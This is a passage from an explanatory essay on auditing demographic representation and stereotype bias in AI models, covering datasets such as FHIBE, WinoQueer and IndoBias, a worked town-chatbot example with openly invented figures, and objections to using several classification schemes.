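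The detailed labels helped the team explain some gaps between groups. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and the researchers traced this to a greater variety of hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model handle different hairstyles better, without collecting more women's faces. In another test, software that detects people in images performed better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but on people with lighter skin in FACET, an earlier benchmark. When the team looked only at FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, one detector showed no significant difference by skin tone. An auditor with only skin-tone labels would have had no explanation for the contradictory results.

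Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and kept just over a third of them. Checking, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to about $74 per published picture, not counting the time of 25 staff who worked on the project for at least part of two to three years. Even so, combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of only nine pictures each.

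Paying people fairly also attracted fraud. Vendors offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to send in somebody else's photographs. Self-descriptions are unreliable when the person filling in the form isn't the person in the picture. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, then checked 400 of the remaining people at random and found pictures of 14 of them online.

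Auditors who label generated faces by eye could use FHIBE to check their raters' labels, although it cannot supply self-descriptions for the generated faces themselves. If the licence allows it, the raters could label a sample of FHIBE photographs in the same way, and the auditors could see how often those labels differ from the photographed people's own answers.

### Benchmarks built with the people they describe

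*WinoQueer* (2023), a test for anti-LGBTQ+ bias in language models, is based on a large survey of LGBTQ+ people rather than a list of legally protected characteristics. The researchers found substantial bias in the models they tested, and no significant link between model size and score. They then trained 16 models further on either news about queer issues or tweets by queer people. Both kinds of text could reduce the measured bias, but the tweets generally worked better.

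The researchers conclude that a community's direct input is valuable for correcting models as well as testing them. This is encouraging, but the survey and the tweets both came from people willing to discuss being queer with researchers or in public. A model could improve on their concerns without improving on those of queer people who discuss it in neither setting.

In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) built a test around Indonesia, which has more than 1,300 ethnic groups, nearly all of which would be "Asian" on an American form. Three of the researchers drafted pairs of sentences that differ in one word, for example calling Sundanese people friendly or stiff. Five native Indonesian speakers then judged the pairs, and the team kept the 544 that at least three of the five recognised as reflecting a local stereotype. GPT-5 translated these into Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar,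 and a native speaker of each language corrected the translations.

A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, so 50% means no overall preference. On religion and ideology, Qwen3-8B scored 59% in Indonesian and 73% in Makasar. Hanif and colleagues suggest that local languages may amplify religious stereotypes. But only 49 pairs cover this subject, so the difference is just seven pairs. On family roles, moreover, the same model scored much higher in Indonesian.

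Hanif and colleagues explain that, under the agreement rule, a small group without a widely known stereotype can't appear in the pairs, although models may treat it badly. They therefore added a second test with 336 groups, institutions and names from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit. In one example, a model labelled the Korowai, a marginalised people in Papua, "lawless" and the Sundanese "law-abiding". This test considered only groups in Wikidata and covers 81 ethnic groups, about 6% of the country's total.

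The researchers concealed the names of government institutions and presidential candidates in their charts to protect reputations, but they named the ethnic groups. They asked readers not to draw conclusions about any particular community. Before publishing, an auditor who adds a small group to a test should consider that the group may become visible mainly through an insult that a model produced.

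### Comparing faces without naming a race

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to audit generated faces without assigning them a race or gender. They prompted three image generators for portraits, varying the words for ethnicity and gender, and used software to group the pictures by visual similarity. They then generated pictures of people in many occupations and checked which groups these most resembled.

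Suppose most of the portraits in one group came from prompts for a "White man", and 600 of 1,000 pictures of chief executives fall into this group but only 150 of 1,000 pictures of cleaners do. The auditor can report this difference without labelling any face as White. Luccioni and colleagues found that all three generators, now long out of date, over-represented the groups associated with whiteness and masculinity.

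This method applies labels to the prompts instead of the faces. An auditor still chooses which ethnic terms to try, and the result depends on how the generator depicts them. If the generator gives every "Native American" a feather headdress, the method will put a picture of a Native American lawyer in a suit in another group, and the auditor will not notice the error.

Another approach relies on human judgements of similarity. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) showed people three faces at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and trained a model on the answers. However, it measured the diversity of its set of faces with demographic labels inferred by algorithms and annotators. The paper also acknowledges that the model may do badly on faces whose features did not stand out to the judges.

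Later researchers have often gone back to labelling. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) measures how alike a generator's pictures of people of the same race look, which requires knowing their race first. For *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), researchers inferred the gender of generated lawyers. They considered the baseline bias too hard to estimate, so they studied only how the bias changed with the generator's settings.

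This return to labels makes sense. Grouping by similarity can show that pictures of two occupations differ, but a developer who wants to know whether women are missing has to identify the women. The method is probably most useful as a first search for patterns that the auditor's list would miss.

### One audit under three schemes

Suppose an American town wants a chatbot to write introductions by fictional residents for staff training, and an auditor checks whether these residents resemble the town's real population. The auditor asks the chatbot 1,000 times to introduce itself as a resident and describe its family's background. Raters then label each introduction under three schemes, using only what the text mentions. All figures in this example are invented.

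- The official scheme uses the federal categories, and the town's official statistics provide the reference. Assume that these leave Brazilians out of "Hispanic or Latino", as American statistics usually do.
- The local scheme comes from meetings with residents' associations. It lists Haitians, Cape Verdeans, Dominicans, Brazilians and others separately. The associations count Cape Verdeans as Black and Brazilians as Latino, and the reference comes from ancestry data.
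- For free self-description, a panel of 400 residents chosen at random answers the same question as the chatbot. The auditor counts only people and characters who call themselves Black or Latino, or use a close equivalent such as "African American" or "Hispanic".

The third scheme requires some interpretation, because a resident "from Salvador" may come from El Salvador or from the Brazilian city of Salvador. Star and Bowker, writing about library catalogues, compare a researcher who tries to understand such everyday terms to an anthropologist. In this audit, the auditor can ask the panel what a term means.

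The ratio in the table is the share of introductions divided by the share of residents, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares match. Thirty introductions give no usable background, and the last column shows what the ratio would be if all 30 belonged to the group in question.

| Group and scheme | Residents | Introductions | Ratio | Ratio with all unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, official | 15% | 6% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
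| Black, local | 17% | 7% | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Black, self-description | 12% | 5% | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Latino, official | 18% | 18% | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Latino, local | 28% | 19% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Latino, self-description | 12% | 17% | 1.42 | 1.67 |

Under every scheme, the chatbot writes 40% to 42% as many Black residents as it should, and the unclear cases could not close the gap. The panel is small, but chance is also unlikely to explain the gap there, which is seven percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.5.

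Depending on the scheme, the chatbot writes too few Latino residents, the right number, or too many, with ratios ranging from 0.68 to 1.42. The auditor should report all three ratios rather than their average of 1.03, which would suggest that nothing is wrong. The range shows how much the result depends on the labels. It is not a confidence interval, and each ratio has its own sampling error.

The auditor can also find out why the schemes disagree. Counting Brazilians as Latino raises the Latino share of residents by ten points but the Latino share of introductions by only one, so the chatbot hardly ever writes about Brazilians, who are a tenth of the town. That finding is more useful to the town than any of the three ratios, and it holds whether or not Brazilians are classified as Latino.

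The panel's answers suggest that the chatbot's Latino characters are more likely to use that label than real Latino residents are. About 72 of the 400 residents would be Latino under the official scheme, but only 48 used that word or a close equivalent. Many of the others just named a country. The official scheme counts 180 of the chatbot's characters as Latino, and 170 characters used such a word.

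### Objections to using several schemes

An auditor with three classification schemes can publish only the one that gives the desired result. In the example, a vendor could report only the official figures and pass the audit for Latino representation, while a critic could report only the local ones. Suppose a biased model has a 30% chance of passing under any one scheme. If the results were independent, its chance of passing under at least one of the three would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Real schemes overlap, so the chance would be lower, but there would still be an incentive to report selectively.

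The auditor can largely prevent schemes from being chosen to suit the results by publishing the schemes, the coding rules and the claims to be tested before generating any outputs, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. A vendor can still try schemes privately and register the favourable ones, so it would help if somebody outside the company chose at least one.

An auditor who fixes the schemes in advance should still be able to report an unexpected group found among the "other" answers and revise the categories later. The simplest solution is to keep the registered schemes unchanged for the main result, report the new group as exploratory, and add it to the list for the next audit.

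Revision also makes results harder to compare. If the town switched from the official definition of Latino to the local one next year, the ratio would fall from 1.00 to 0.68 without any change in the chatbot. Reporting results under one common scheme every time avoids this, and when the common scheme changes, the auditor can label one set of outputs under both versions. Bowker and Star describe working systems with enough shared structure for forms and statistics and enough flexibility for local variation. FHIBE scores will also become harder to compare as people withdraw and Sony replaces their pictures, so anyone who publishes a score should state which version of the collection they used.

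Finer schemes also produce small groups. In the example, the chatbot wrote only ten introductions by Brazilians. This count is low enough to show that the chatbot underrepresents them, but ten introductions are far too few to judge how it portrays them. To judge that, the auditor would have to request more introductions by Brazilians and leave these out of the representation count.

Privacy limits how much of the panel's wording an auditor can publish. The phrase "a deaf Cape Verdean grandfather" may identify someone in a town where few people would describe themselves that way. The auditor can publish grouped terms and let a second auditor check the originals under restricted access. Where the European deletion rules require the originals to be deleted, later auditors can't regroup the answers.

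At $10 each, 400 written answers would cost $4,000, plus the work of finding a random sample and interpreting the replies. That is a small fraction of what Sony spent, because the panel provides no photographs. An auditor who can't afford this can still complete a CIRCSheet and report an official and a local scheme.

Disagreement within a community is harder to deal with, since more money doesn't settle whether Brazilians are Latino or whether Cape Verdeans are Black. When the choice of definition changes the result, the auditor can report both versions and note who objected to each. Hanif and colleagues dropped any pair that fewer than three of their five speakers recognised. They could have kept those pairs in a separate file with the number of votes, since two speakers who recognised a stereotype may have come from the region where people use it. Readers can follow only so many definitions,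 so somebody has to choose which ones go in the main table. The published plan should include that choice, the name of whoever made it, and a way for residents to object before the next audit.
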